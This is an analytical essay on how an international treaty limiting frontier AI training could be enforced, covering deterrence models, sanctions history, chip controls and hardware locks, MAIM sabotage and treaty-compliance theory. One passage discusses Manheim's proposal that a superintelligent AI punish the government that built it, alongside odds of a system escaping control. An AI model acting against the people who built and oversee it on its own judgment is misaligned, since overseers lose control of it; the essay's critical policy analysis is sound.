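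Barnett responds to this worry by arguing that leaders concerned enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be concerned enough to enforce the rules. This argument has some merit, since a government that has given up a profitable technology out of fear has shown that it takes the danger seriously, and it has a strong interest in making sure others give it up too. But Barnett makes the argument in a single sentence, just after conceding that leaders might be unwilling to commit to extreme measures such as military force.

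There are other reasons for doubt. Restraining a few domestic companies is far less risky than confronting a nuclear power, so a leader could be worried enough to do the first but not the second. The leaders who sign an agreement will leave office, and their successors may keep it only out of habit or for its trade benefits. Barnett himself expects disagreement over how much risk a newly trained model poses. A violator would surely say that its model was safe, and a government that wanted to avoid a crisis would have a strong incentive to believe it.

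Once a forbidden model exists, punishing its owner can only prevent later violations, perhaps by other states, while the burdens of punishing begin immediately. States are therefore most tempted to leave a violation unpunished when they discover it late, which is also when the deterrence condition requires the heaviest penalty.

### The risk of punishing the innocent

Inspectors also make mistakes in the other direction. Let f be the probability that a state that keeps the rules suffers the penalty anyway. Keeping the rules then costs it f × L on average, so they are less attractive compared with cheating, and the required chance of detection rises to

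p > (G + f × L) / (G + L).

A small chance of wrongful punishment, f, barely weakens deterrence. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 5, raising f from 0 to 0.1 raises the minimum chance of punishing a violator, p, needed for deterrence from 0.67 to 0.70. If f is as large as p, though, an honest state is as likely to be punished as a cheat, and no penalty can deter cheating.

The risk of wrongful punishment has a bigger effect on whether states join at all. Suppose membership is worth 2 to a state after the costs of keeping the rules, the gain from cheating is 10, and inspectors catch half of all violations in time. If the chance of wrongful punishment is 5%, the penalty must be above about 11 to deter cheating and below 40 for an honest state to want to join. If the chance is 20%, the penalty must be above about 17 to deter cheating and below 10 to attract members, so no penalty does both.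 These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why better detection differs from heavier penalties. Both deter cheating, but heavier penalties also discourage honest states from joining, while better detection doesn't make membership any worse.

Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. The IAEA usually sets the false alarm rate for its statistical tests at 5% or less. At 5%, independent monthly tests would give an honest site a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. At the IAEA, a false alarm leads to an investigation rather than a penalty, which keeps f, the chance of punishing an innocent state, far below the alarm rate. AI inspectors who had to act within days would have much less time to investigate, so the faster an agreement punishes, the more innocent states it is likely to punish. The United States and China, whose membership matters most, could also most easily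 stay out if they thought the risk was too high.

### What the threat of sanctions did for nuclear weapons

The best evidence on deterrence by punishment probably comes from American sanctions against states that sought nuclear weapons. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that counting how many sanctioned states gave up their weapons programs misses most of the sanctions' effect.

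He argues that leaders consider the risk of sanctions before they start a weapons programme. If the threat is credible, governments that depend heavily on the United States never start one, so they are never sanctioned. The governments that go ahead are mostly isolated and have little to lose, so sanctions predictably fail to change their behaviour. This is a selection effect, because the governments that are sanctioned differ systematically from those that were deterred, which cannot be observed.

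Judging a sanctions policy only by the sanctions that were imposed can be misleading. Suppose 20 governments want a nuclear bomb, of which 15 depend on the United States and 5 do not. The threat of sanctions deters all 15 dependent governments. The other 5 start programmes and are sanctioned, and one of them gives in. The sanctions that were imposed have a success rate of only 20%, but the policy as a whole stops 16 of the 20 governments.

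To test the argument, Miller combined a statistical analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 with a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The wide sample addresses the selection problem because it includes states that never started a programme. Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made the threat of sanctions credible, which allows a comparison of the periods before and after. He found that from then on sanctions did not halt programmes already under way, but did deter states from starting them. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of him, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since.

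South Korea and Taiwan are harder to explain by deterrence, since both had started nuclear programmes before stopping under American pressure. Miller explains in his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), that a threat can also end a programme when the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Such a government would not have started if it had understood the threat, so the two cases fit his theory reasonably well.

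The study cannot show how much of the decline sanctions caused. Miller notes that dependent states were probably also more sensitive to norms that the United States promoted. Many also had American security guarantees, which gave them less need for a bomb. The 1970s brought other changes too, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970. But the point about selection is hard to dispute, and it means that a poor record for imposed sanctions is weak evidence against threatening them.

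Under Miller's theory, the threat of sanctions should work well on middle-sized countries that rely on a great power for trade or protection. The theory also implies that the threat is least likely to deter the United States and China, the states most able to build frontier AI, because neither depends on the other for its security.

He has also become more worried about the threat itself. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, he writes that the United States has repeatedly broken the assurance that states will escape punishment if they hold back. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the first Gulf War and remained under crippling sanctions. Libya gave up its programmes, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its government. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with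 Iran despite evidence that Iran was complying. In the terms used above, these cases raise f.

The threat also depends on American domestic politics. In a roundtable on Miller's later book, a reviewer for ISSF, a forum for security scholars, asked whether Congress could keep up its active role in nonproliferation now that the parties are so polarised. The same doubt would apply to every country that promised to enforce a decades-long AI agreement.

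### Punishment larger than any gain

A penalty that grows with G could still deter violations when G is very large. If L is always k × G, the probability of detection needed for deterrence doesn't depend on G. It must exceed 1 / (1 + k) if detection is timely and 1 / k if it is late. With k = 2, these thresholds are 33% and 50%.

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a public agreement along these lines, under which violators would suffer more than in proportion to any advantage they gained. States would run into the problems above if they had to carry this out. Only the violator knows what its model is worth, and a state that had gained a decisive lead might be too powerful for anyone to punish. The threat would therefore be least believable when the violator's advantage was largest, which is when the agreement calls for the heaviest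 punishment.

Manheim suggests a different punisher, the future superintelligent AI itself. If people had widely endorsed the agreement beforehand, it would be in the system's training data, and a system that shared human values would understand that its creators had built it by betraying the agreement. It could then refuse to reward them, or punish them. This would address the problem of late detection, because the system would know how it came to exist and nobody would need to find the project early. The more powerful the system was, the heavier the penalty it could impose.

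The proposal's weak point is that a cheating government may not expect its system to behave this way. Suppose the government hopes to gain G by cheating. It sees a 30% chance that the system will punish it, a 60% chance that the system will simply obey, and a 10% chance that the system will escape control and leave it worse off by 5G. Without Manheim's agreement, both of the first two outcomes bring it G, so its average result is 0.9G − 0.5G, or 0.4G, and cheating is worthwhile. With the agreement, and a punishment that leaves it worse off by G overall, the average is −0.3G + 0.6G − 0.5G, or −0.2G, so the proposal can deter cheating. But if the government puts obedience at 80% and punishment at 10%, with the same risk of escape, the average under the agreement is 0.2G and cheating is worthwhile again.

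The government can also influence these odds, because it decides what to train for. A government that intended to break a treaty would presumably try to build a system that obeyed the government and did not care about the treaty. Manheim concedes that this is possible, but thinks it would be disastrous for the builders, since nobody could trust such a system. That may be true, but governments usually want weapons and officials that follow orders, and a government confident enough to cheat would probably be confident that it could control the system. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives at least marginally, which seems reasonable for a project aimed at superintelligence. The agreement would not deter smaller violations, however. Training a model with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP would break the strictest draft treaty, but the model would have no power to punish the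 state that built it.

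## Preventing violations by withholding chips or disrupting projects

A government cannot train a large model without chips or without power for its data centre, even if it has little fear of sanctions. Enforcers can therefore pursue the deterrence goal by making a violation impossible instead of making it not worthwhile. Withholding chips does not depend on anyone's willingness to punish, whereas enforcers who disrupt a project must accept the risk that the other government will retaliate.

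### Withholding chips

A coalition can withhold chips at several points in the supply chain. In a post on countries outside its proposed agreement, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) notes that American firms, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips. Controls near the start of the chain, such as a ban on selling lithography machines, take years to have much effect but are hard to get around. A ban on finished chips works immediately, but countries find ways around it sooner.

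| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell lithography machines | New plants for the most advanced chips | Machines already installed, and chips already made |
| Refusing to sell high-bandwidth memory | Competitive AI chips built around home-made processors | Stockpiled memory |
| Refusing to sell finished chips | Open purchases of large clusters | Smuggling, renting chips abroad, and chips already sold |
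| Tracking new chips from the factory | Unnoticed diversion of new chips | Chips made before tracking began |
| Location checks built into chips | Moving a chip unnoticed | What the chip is doing |
| Locks or licences built into chips | Forbidden use, even by the chip's owner | Chips without the lock, and tampering |

The narrow supply chain is also fragile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. A war there could halt TSMC's production, which would slow violators but also leave the coalition with fewer chips to offer states that keep the rules.

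Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. A state that splits a training run between many small sites has no single large building for a satellite to find, but the chips at all those sites were made in the same few factories. Once authorities have located a chip, they can watch it with cameras or check its location by timing its replies to signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 km from the server. This method is vulnerable to theft of the secret key that identifies the chip, because anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer instead.

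Unlike location checks, some hardware mechanisms can prevent a chip from being used. In a design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a secure processor next to the AI chip can record the contents of the chip's memory and control which other chips it communicates with. A protective enclosure destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The processor could also enforce a licence that expires unless an authority renews it, so a smuggled chip would eventually stop working. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Owners would have to hand over their chips to have it fitted, which a government hiding a cluster would not do.

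A cruder lock limits how fast groups of chips can exchange data. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The chips can still serve customers over a slow connection, because questions and answers are mostly short texts. Training across many such groups is much harder, because the chips must keep exchanging their adjustments to the weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, a full exchange moves 200 gigabytes, which takes more than four hours at 100 megabits per second. A large run needs many thousands of exchanges, though better methods of distributed training could reduce the traffic. Each group could also train a model by itself. A group of 128 H100s would need some 600 years to reach 10^27 FLOP but only about seven and a half months to reach 10^24, so this lock alone could not enforce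 the strictest draft's ceiling.

These measures do little about chips that a state already owns and hides. MIRI expects such stocks to shrink as chips break down with use and become obsolete, but this is slow. If a tenth of its chips failed each year, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would still have about 5,900 after five years, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in five days. Ageing would help more if the ceiling were 10^27 FLOP, which the same 5,900 chips would need over 13 years to reach even if no more of them failed.

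### How much delay is enough

Chip controls will rarely leave a violator with no computing power. Drafters could instead aim to make a prohibited training run take 100 times longer by leaving the violator with 1% of the chips it would otherwise use. A run at the strictest draft's compute ceiling would take months on 100 H100s, compared with days on 10,000. A run of 10^27 FLOP that takes a month on a million chips would take more than eight years on 10,000.

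The delay gives inspectors more chances to find the project before it finishes, even if they get no better at their work. If they have a 5% chance of finding it in any month, a one-month project goes undetected 95% of the time, a ten-month project 60% of the time, and a 100-month project less than 1% of the time.

However, a smaller cluster is also easier to hide. A hundred chips fit in a few racks and draw about as much power as a large shop. If the chance of discovery fell to 0.1% a month, a project lasting 100 months would still go undetected about 90% of the time. A hundredfold slowdown is therefore much more useful if people, purchases or electricity records can also reveal small projects.

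Better algorithms also shorten the delay. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability halves every year. A government with 10,000 H100s could match a model trained today with 10^27 FLOP soonest by waiting two and a half years and then training for about a year and a half. It would finish in four years, instead of the eight it would need if it started training immediately. Four years may still be long enough for inspectors to find the project or for researchers to learn how to control such a system, but if neither happens, the delay only postpones the violation.

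### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for disruption is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might be able to defeat its rivals despite their nuclear weapons. If that state lost control of the system, its rivals would also be in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, and a government that expects sabotage has a reason not to start. Sabotage could begin with covert interference in a training run and escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

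The name echoes mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it afterwards. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to explain why retaliation would not work in the same way here. In a nuclear standoff, let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I a cost that the attacker pays in any case. Attacking is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

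(I + (1 − π) × D) / π.

With D = 1,000 and I = 10, an attacker with a 10% chance of disarming the enemy needs a prize above 9,100, while one with a 90% chance needs only about 122. Secure retaliatory forces discourage attacks by keeping this chance, π, low. In the model, a state that is first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks, and keeps control of it dominates its rivals completely. The rivals can no longer retaliate after that, so any threat has to take effect earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that MAIM relies on pre-emption, and say that critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of retaliation.

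The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would bring such dominance. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI would enable neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence, since a nuclear power could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks and deliver weapons by other means. In the same volume, Karl Mueller in effect replies that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that mistakenly feared a rival's project could attack it.

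Governments have sabotaged weapons projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear project and later cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean projects. The results were mixed, since North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. For MAIM to do better, rivals must be able to see a project, recognise when it has gone too far, stop it in time and avoid a war. Critics have raised objections to each of these requirements.

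Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state could hide a project from rivals by training a model underground or spreading the work between many sites. They add that rivals might misjudge how dangerous the system was even if the state worked in the open. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and too hot to put underground easily, and that most AI companies' security is lax enough for a capable state to see inside.

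Their answer works better for the size of a project than for its capabilities, which even developers often fail to predict. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), also finds the proposal circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state may need inspections to know when to make the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to begin with espionage and develop into agreed verification. That is possible, but the threat would then be least reliable in the early years.

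**Can states agree on a red line?** Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. Abecassis objects that AI will take over research gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. The line also comes very late, and fully automated research might produce a dangerous system before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence.

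They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may never have wanted to. An attack on a power grid is also clearly hostile, whereas training a larger model is ordinary business until a rule forbids it. Abecassis would draw the line earlier, around chip production or the concentration of computing power. A compute threshold in a treaty would set such a line, and both sides would know where it was, though it would be a poor measure of danger.

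Abecassis thinks sabotage would mostly delay an AI project rather than stop it. Developers who discover a corrupted training run can go back to an earlier copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If sabotage destroyed 11% of a project's chips, training would take about 12% longer. In the war games Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides but never halted AI development, though he acknowledges that the sample is small. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

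If sabotage is the only penalty, it may also deter very little. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued that a government loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. In the earlier deterrence condition, the loss L is then roughly what the government spent. If the model is worth 100 and the project costs 5, sabotage must succeed more than 95% of the time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival goes ahead, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, might choose less dangerous methods and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. They also argue that states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. These are reasonable arguments that MAIM could delay a rival, but a state that expected only a delay might still start.

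Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can also deter sabotage. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the opposite possibility, that a state might accept some risk of nuclear war to avoid an existential threat to its sovereignty, which would make its threats more credible but also much more dangerous. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) treats it as an open question how far an attack on AI infrastructure would escalate a conflict, and whether AI companies and scientists would be legal targets in wartime.

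Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race to superintelligence and argue that clear communication and gradual escalation would reduce them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) offer some support in *Against racing to AGI*, where they list preventive war among the risks of a race and suggest that carefully designed deterrence might help states avoid one. But MAIM could also add a danger. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja hope governments will become more accepting of attacks on rival projects, but a government that did could attack a harmless project by mistake.

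Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* later put numbers on the argument, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads and China tries to stop it. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. The figures are one analyst's judgements, but they suggest that an agreement should not rely on sabotage happening by default, or on the targeted country backing down.

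RAND researchers have proposed something close to the opposite of MAIM. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse and harden their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one side could seize control. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour a more resilient AI industry. If progress is gradual, resilience makes preventive war less tempting, but it would also protect a project that broke an agreement. Delaney notes that a government that preferred MAIM would instead build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid the highest level of security so that rivals could see inside. The weaker security would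 also make the models easier to steal.

### Threats, attacks and demands

Disruption can serve either goal, depending on how enforcers use it. The parties could try to deter governments from building sites like the undeclared warehouse with 10,000 H100-equivalents by announcing in advance that they would cut the power to any such site. If a government built one anyway, cutting the power would serve the compliance goal by denying the government its model. Telling the government to switch the chips off by noon the next day or lose its power line would be compellence, which also serves the compliance goal.

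A demand to stop a training run gives the operators time to continue training and to copy the model. It may also alert the government to a planned cyberattack, which it can then prevent by disconnecting its machines or repairing the weakness. Enforcers who want to be sure of stopping the run may therefore prefer to give no warning.

Covert sabotage is a poor way to change a government's conduct. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it, and also that early attacks can signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. An unexplained fault can make a project look riskier, but the victim may not know that it was an attack, let alone whose demand to meet. Enforcers who want a government to stop have to say who they are and what would satisfy them.

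Hendrycks and Khoja also think that states could threaten sabotage to push reluctant rivals towards transparency. Abecassis expects governments to resist such blackmail, and warns that others would have to scrutinise anything they disclosed under pressure. Even successful attacks may have to be repeated. Iran's opponents have sabotaged its nuclear programme repeatedly, which suggests that each attack delayed the programme without persuading the government to abandon it.

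### States outside the agreement

A state that never joined the agreement cannot breach it, so the coalition cannot bring that state back into compliance. The coalition can still withhold chips, threaten or sabotage a project, or try to persuade the state to join.

MIRI argues that a coalition including the United States, China and the countries that control the chip supply chain could contain everybody else. Members would stop exporting advanced chips and the machines that make them, and would monitor their own data centres to prevent outsiders from training models there remotely. They would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere. Outsiders would gradually be left with ageing chips and few leading researchers. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own large clusters. MIRI's draft agreement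 would also allow protective actions against any state that moved towards superintelligence, whether or not it had signed.

The coalition would also try to make membership attractive. MIRI suggests giving members access to shared computing power for beneficial uses, and giving poorer countries technical help and part of the money for monitoring. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and perhaps broader sanctions. This pressure could work because most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. In the nuclear case, the threat of American sanctions similarly seems to have deterred states that depended on the United States.

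MIRI admits that outsiders would cause trouble even if they never built a dangerous system. Members would have to pay to monitor them, and could secretly move their own research there. Companies in non-member states would have lower costs, which would give companies elsewhere a reason to lobby against joining. Outsiders could also continue research on chips and algorithms, though MIRI thinks a state with few chips would need many years of this research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. The more serious risk is probably that members lose confidence that they can stop an outsider's project, in which case those with their own chips might leave the agreement and join the race.

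Exclusion also gives outsiders a reason to build their own supply chain. How much this matters depends mostly on which states are outside. A small country would have to reproduce the work of ASML, TSMC and the memory makers, and MIRI is probably right that this would be close to impossible if the United States, China and their close allies were all members. If China stayed out, the coalition would be excluding a country that has a large electronics industry and is already trying to replicate every step of the supply chain. MIRI describes China's progress as slow, but a ban with no end date would give China a strong reason to continue, and any chips it made would have no foreign trackers or locks.

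Offering outsiders computing power would only partly remove that incentive, because the coalition could cut off their access whenever it disapproved of their conduct. Selling them locked chips for ordinary commercial use might reduce it more, since cheap imports would make it harder for domestic chipmakers to find customers. But their armed forces would still have reason to want chips that no foreign government could switch off.

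## Inducing a violator to change course

Once a government has built a forbidden data centre, the threats meant to prevent it have failed. Other states then have to get that government to shut the site down, correct the breach and stay within the rules. They can do so only under certain conditions, and treaty scholars disagree about how often pressure is needed.

### What the compliance goal requires

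Enforcers need to know who is breaking the rules, and some government or inspector has to be willing to say so. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection, which the accused state may not refuse. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) reports that governments have tended not to use this right when a great power backed the violator, and therefore proposes that unusual computing activity trigger inspections automatically. Even an official finding may lead to little. In 2021, Syria lost its privileges in the organisation that oversees the convention, but stronger measures stalled in the UN Security Council, where Russia supported Syria and has a veto (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). The United States and China could each veto such measures against themselves.

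The violator must also be able to meet the demand, as the Soviet Union could when the United States demanded that it remove its missiles from Cuba. The demand should stay the same. If enforcers add a new condition whenever the violator meets an old one, the violator learns that giving in achieves nothing.

A violator that agrees to change course then has to prove that it has complied. This is much easier when the demand concerns chips and future training than when it requires destroying weights, because nobody can confirm that every copy of a model is gone.

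Finally, the violator has to believe that the pressure will end if it stops and continue if it doesn't. Let V be what the government loses by giving up its project, and P the damage that lasting pressure would do to it. Let q be the chance that the pressure lasts if the government carries on, and r the chance that the pressure ends if it stops. Carrying on then costs it q × P on average, while stopping costs it V + (1 − r) × P. Stopping is the better choice when

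(q + r − 1) × P > V.

If V is 10 and both chances are 0.9, the pressure must exceed 12.5. If the government sees only an even chance of relief (r = 0.5), the pressure must exceed 25. If q and r add up to 1 or less, no amount of pressure is enough, because stopping does not improve the government's prospects. Heavier sanctions can therefore make up for some doubt about relief, but not for a complete lack of trust in it.

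### Why states break treaties

Pressure is unnecessary if the violator never meant to break the rules. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that violators usually don't mean to. They offer this as a working assumption, since nobody could count every time states have kept or broken their word. Their reasons are that states negotiate treaties to suit their interests, sometimes over many years, and that civil servants then follow the rules routinely, while an official who proposes an outright violation must do a lot of persuading. They also cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who searched two centuries of American foreign policy and found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which the government faced a serious question of whether to keep an inconvenient commitment.

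Chayes and Chayes attribute most apparent violations to three causes, one of which is ambiguity. A 1972 arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union forbade deliberate concealment that hindered verification, yet the United States put opaque shelters over its missile silos while working on them, and the two sides settled the issue only in a later treaty. An AI agreement would have many similar ambiguities. For example, if a developer trains two models separately and then merges them, it is unclear whether that counts as one training run or two.

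Another cause is incapacity. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported how much of the chemicals they used. Most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. Incapacity is common when a treaty is really meant to change what private companies do, as is largely the case with frontier AI, because the government has to write and enforce domestic rules before anything changes. The third cause is that a state may need years to carry out what it has promised, so an early assessment makes it look like a violator.

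To address these causes, Chayes and Chayes recommend better ways of settling disputes over what a treaty means, technical and financial help, and more openness. Above all, they rely on persuasion. A government under suspicion has to explain itself, and other states examine its explanations. If none holds up, the government must conform or openly defy the treaty, which is uncomfortable even for a powerful state. They regard sanctions as expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful use, and would reserve them for flagrant cases.

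Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, call this the managerial school. They agree that states mostly keep their treaties and that enforcement has rarely had much to do with it, but argue that this may be because states mostly sign treaties they would find easy to keep. They compare the managerial school's reasoning to that of a school board member who decides that rehearsals are useless because the school orchestra still makes few mistakes after a 75% cut in rehearsals. She has overlooked that the orchestra now plays easier pieces.

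The difficulty of the music corresponds to a treaty's depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty brings larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that would each set tariffs of 100% without an agreement. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each country answers cheating with two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

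The threat of retaliation can deter only so much cheating, because the gains from cheating come immediately and the losses from retaliation come later. In one example, each period is discounted by about 5%, so losing 1 in every future period is equivalent to losing 19 today. Cheating that gains 20 immediately would be worthwhile even if the other side retaliated at that level forever.

Their evidence from arms control is mixed. The early nuclear agreements were shallow, as their argument predicts. The 1972 agreement froze the number of American and Soviet land-based missile launchers roughly where it already was, and its successor, SALT II, left room for nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was ambitious, and its parties broke it often. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers were some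 3,000 tons over the limit, which is too much to blame on unclear wording.

The treaties at the end of the Cold War cut weapons deeply and had no penalties, which is hard for Downs and colleagues to explain. Downs and colleagues reply that these treaties may not have been so deep, since the Soviet Union was changing so much that it might have cut its forces anyway. That is plausible, but it makes their theory hard to refute, because they could say something similar about almost any deep treaty that works without enforcement. A treaty without written penalties can also still depend on the expectation of punishment. Dai reads the evidence from Downs and colleagues as showing that states kept some US-Soviet agreements partly because they expected punishment for any dramatic breach.

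Both schools cite oil tankers as support. From 1954 governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and captains widely ignored the limits because nobody could see what they did. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and nearly all owners complied. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that port officials could easily check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues emphasise that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The explanations are compatible, since the new rule made violations obvious and gave the officials who saw them a penalty they could easily impose. For AI, this favours rules about equipment, such as which chips a data centre may contain, over rules about what its owner does with them.

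### Which account fits a limit on AI

The depth of an AI agreement would vary widely between its members. Most countries have no company that could train a model with 10^24 FLOP, so the strictest draft, which sets its ceiling there, would require almost no change from them. If 150 such countries kept the rules for ten years, the adherence rate would be high but would be very weak evidence that the agreement worked. For the United States and China, the same ceiling would be very deep because developers have already trained models with more compute than it allows. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would be shallower at first and get deeper as companies wanted larger training runs.

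If one of these two countries broke the rules, it would probably do so on purpose, as the enforcement school expects. A government cannot overlook its own project when it takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and it would know that the ceiling forbade the project. It might also expect the gain to be permanent. The victim in the tariff example can retaliate in every later period, but the rivals of a state with decisive AI might not be able to.

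The managerial school probably describes most breaches. Companies will lose track of chips, misjudge how much computation a training run will use or train a model without telling their government. If other states treated all of this as defiance, they would use up their willingness to impose sanctions on cases a technical adviser could settle, and would punish more honest governments. Other states can begin by asking questions, as long as the chips are off in the meantime.

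Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty does not need perfect adherence. Police tolerate drivers who go ten miles an hour over the limit, and most treaties survive a fair amount of cheating. Such tolerance works where each breach does only a little harm. It is a poor approach for a treaty whose drafters fear that one model could be catastrophic, although the same treaty could tolerate late reports and small errors in a chip register.

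A treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires a state to depart from what it would otherwise do, can also change. If leaders in Washington and Beijing came to fear larger models for reasons of their own, a strict ceiling would no longer require them to change much. Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. But nobody knows how to produce such a change of mind deliberately, and an election could reverse it.

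### How often sanctions work

If persuasion fails, the usual next step is economic sanctions. The standard study is Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, which found that sanctions had succeeded in about a third of cases since the First World War. Hufbauer, in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, later extended the count to 224 episodes and explained what "success" means. The country imposing the sanctions must have achieved its goal at least in part, and the sanctions must have contributed substantially to that. Economic pain alone does not count, nor does satisfying voters at home who want their government to do something. Adding up his figures for 1914 to 2014 gives these rates:

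| Goal of the sanctions | Episodes | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 46 | 23 | 50% |
| Regime change and democratisation | 90 | 29 | 32% |
| Disrupting a military adventure | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Weakening a country's military | 32 | 10 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 36 | 10 | 28% |
| All | 224 | 76 | 34% |

A demand to register some chips might count as modest, while a demand to give up a model the violator considers vital to its security would belong near the bottom of the table.

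The political scientist Robert Pape thought even these figures were far too generous. He reexamined an earlier edition of the study, which counted 40 successes in 115 cases, as Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud* reports. Pape accepted only five of the 40, for a success rate of about 5%. In 18 of the others, he thought military force, not sanctions, had decided the outcome. Much of the gap arises because Hufbauer credits sanctions that helped alongside other measures, while Pape counted only cases that nothing else explained equally well.

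Pape's standard is better for judging whether sanctions can work alone, and Hufbauer's for judging whether they are worth including in a wider policy. For an AI agreement, though, partial success may not be enough. Sanctions that led a government to close half of its hidden data centres could count as a success under Hufbauer's definition, but the government could still finish its model in the other half.

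Later summaries give success rates in the same broad range. CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) reports an academic consensus that conventional trade and financial sanctions produce some meaningful change of behaviour in about 40% of cases, and most narrowly targeted sanctions do so in about 20%. Governments like targeted sanctions because they hurt fewer bystanders, but these sanctions evidently also put less pressure on the target.

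Hufbauer's breakdowns of past sanctions are discouraging for American sanctions on China. Sanctions succeeded in 46% of episodes where the two sides had been on cordial terms and 18% where they had been antagonists. They worked against 47% of democracies but 27% of autocracies, whose rulers can shift the pain onto people without power. American sanctions imposed without partners succeeded in 10 of 19 episodes before 1970 and 11 of 54 afterwards. The implications for Chinese sanctions on the United States are less clear, because the United States is a democracy but also a rival with an enormous economy.

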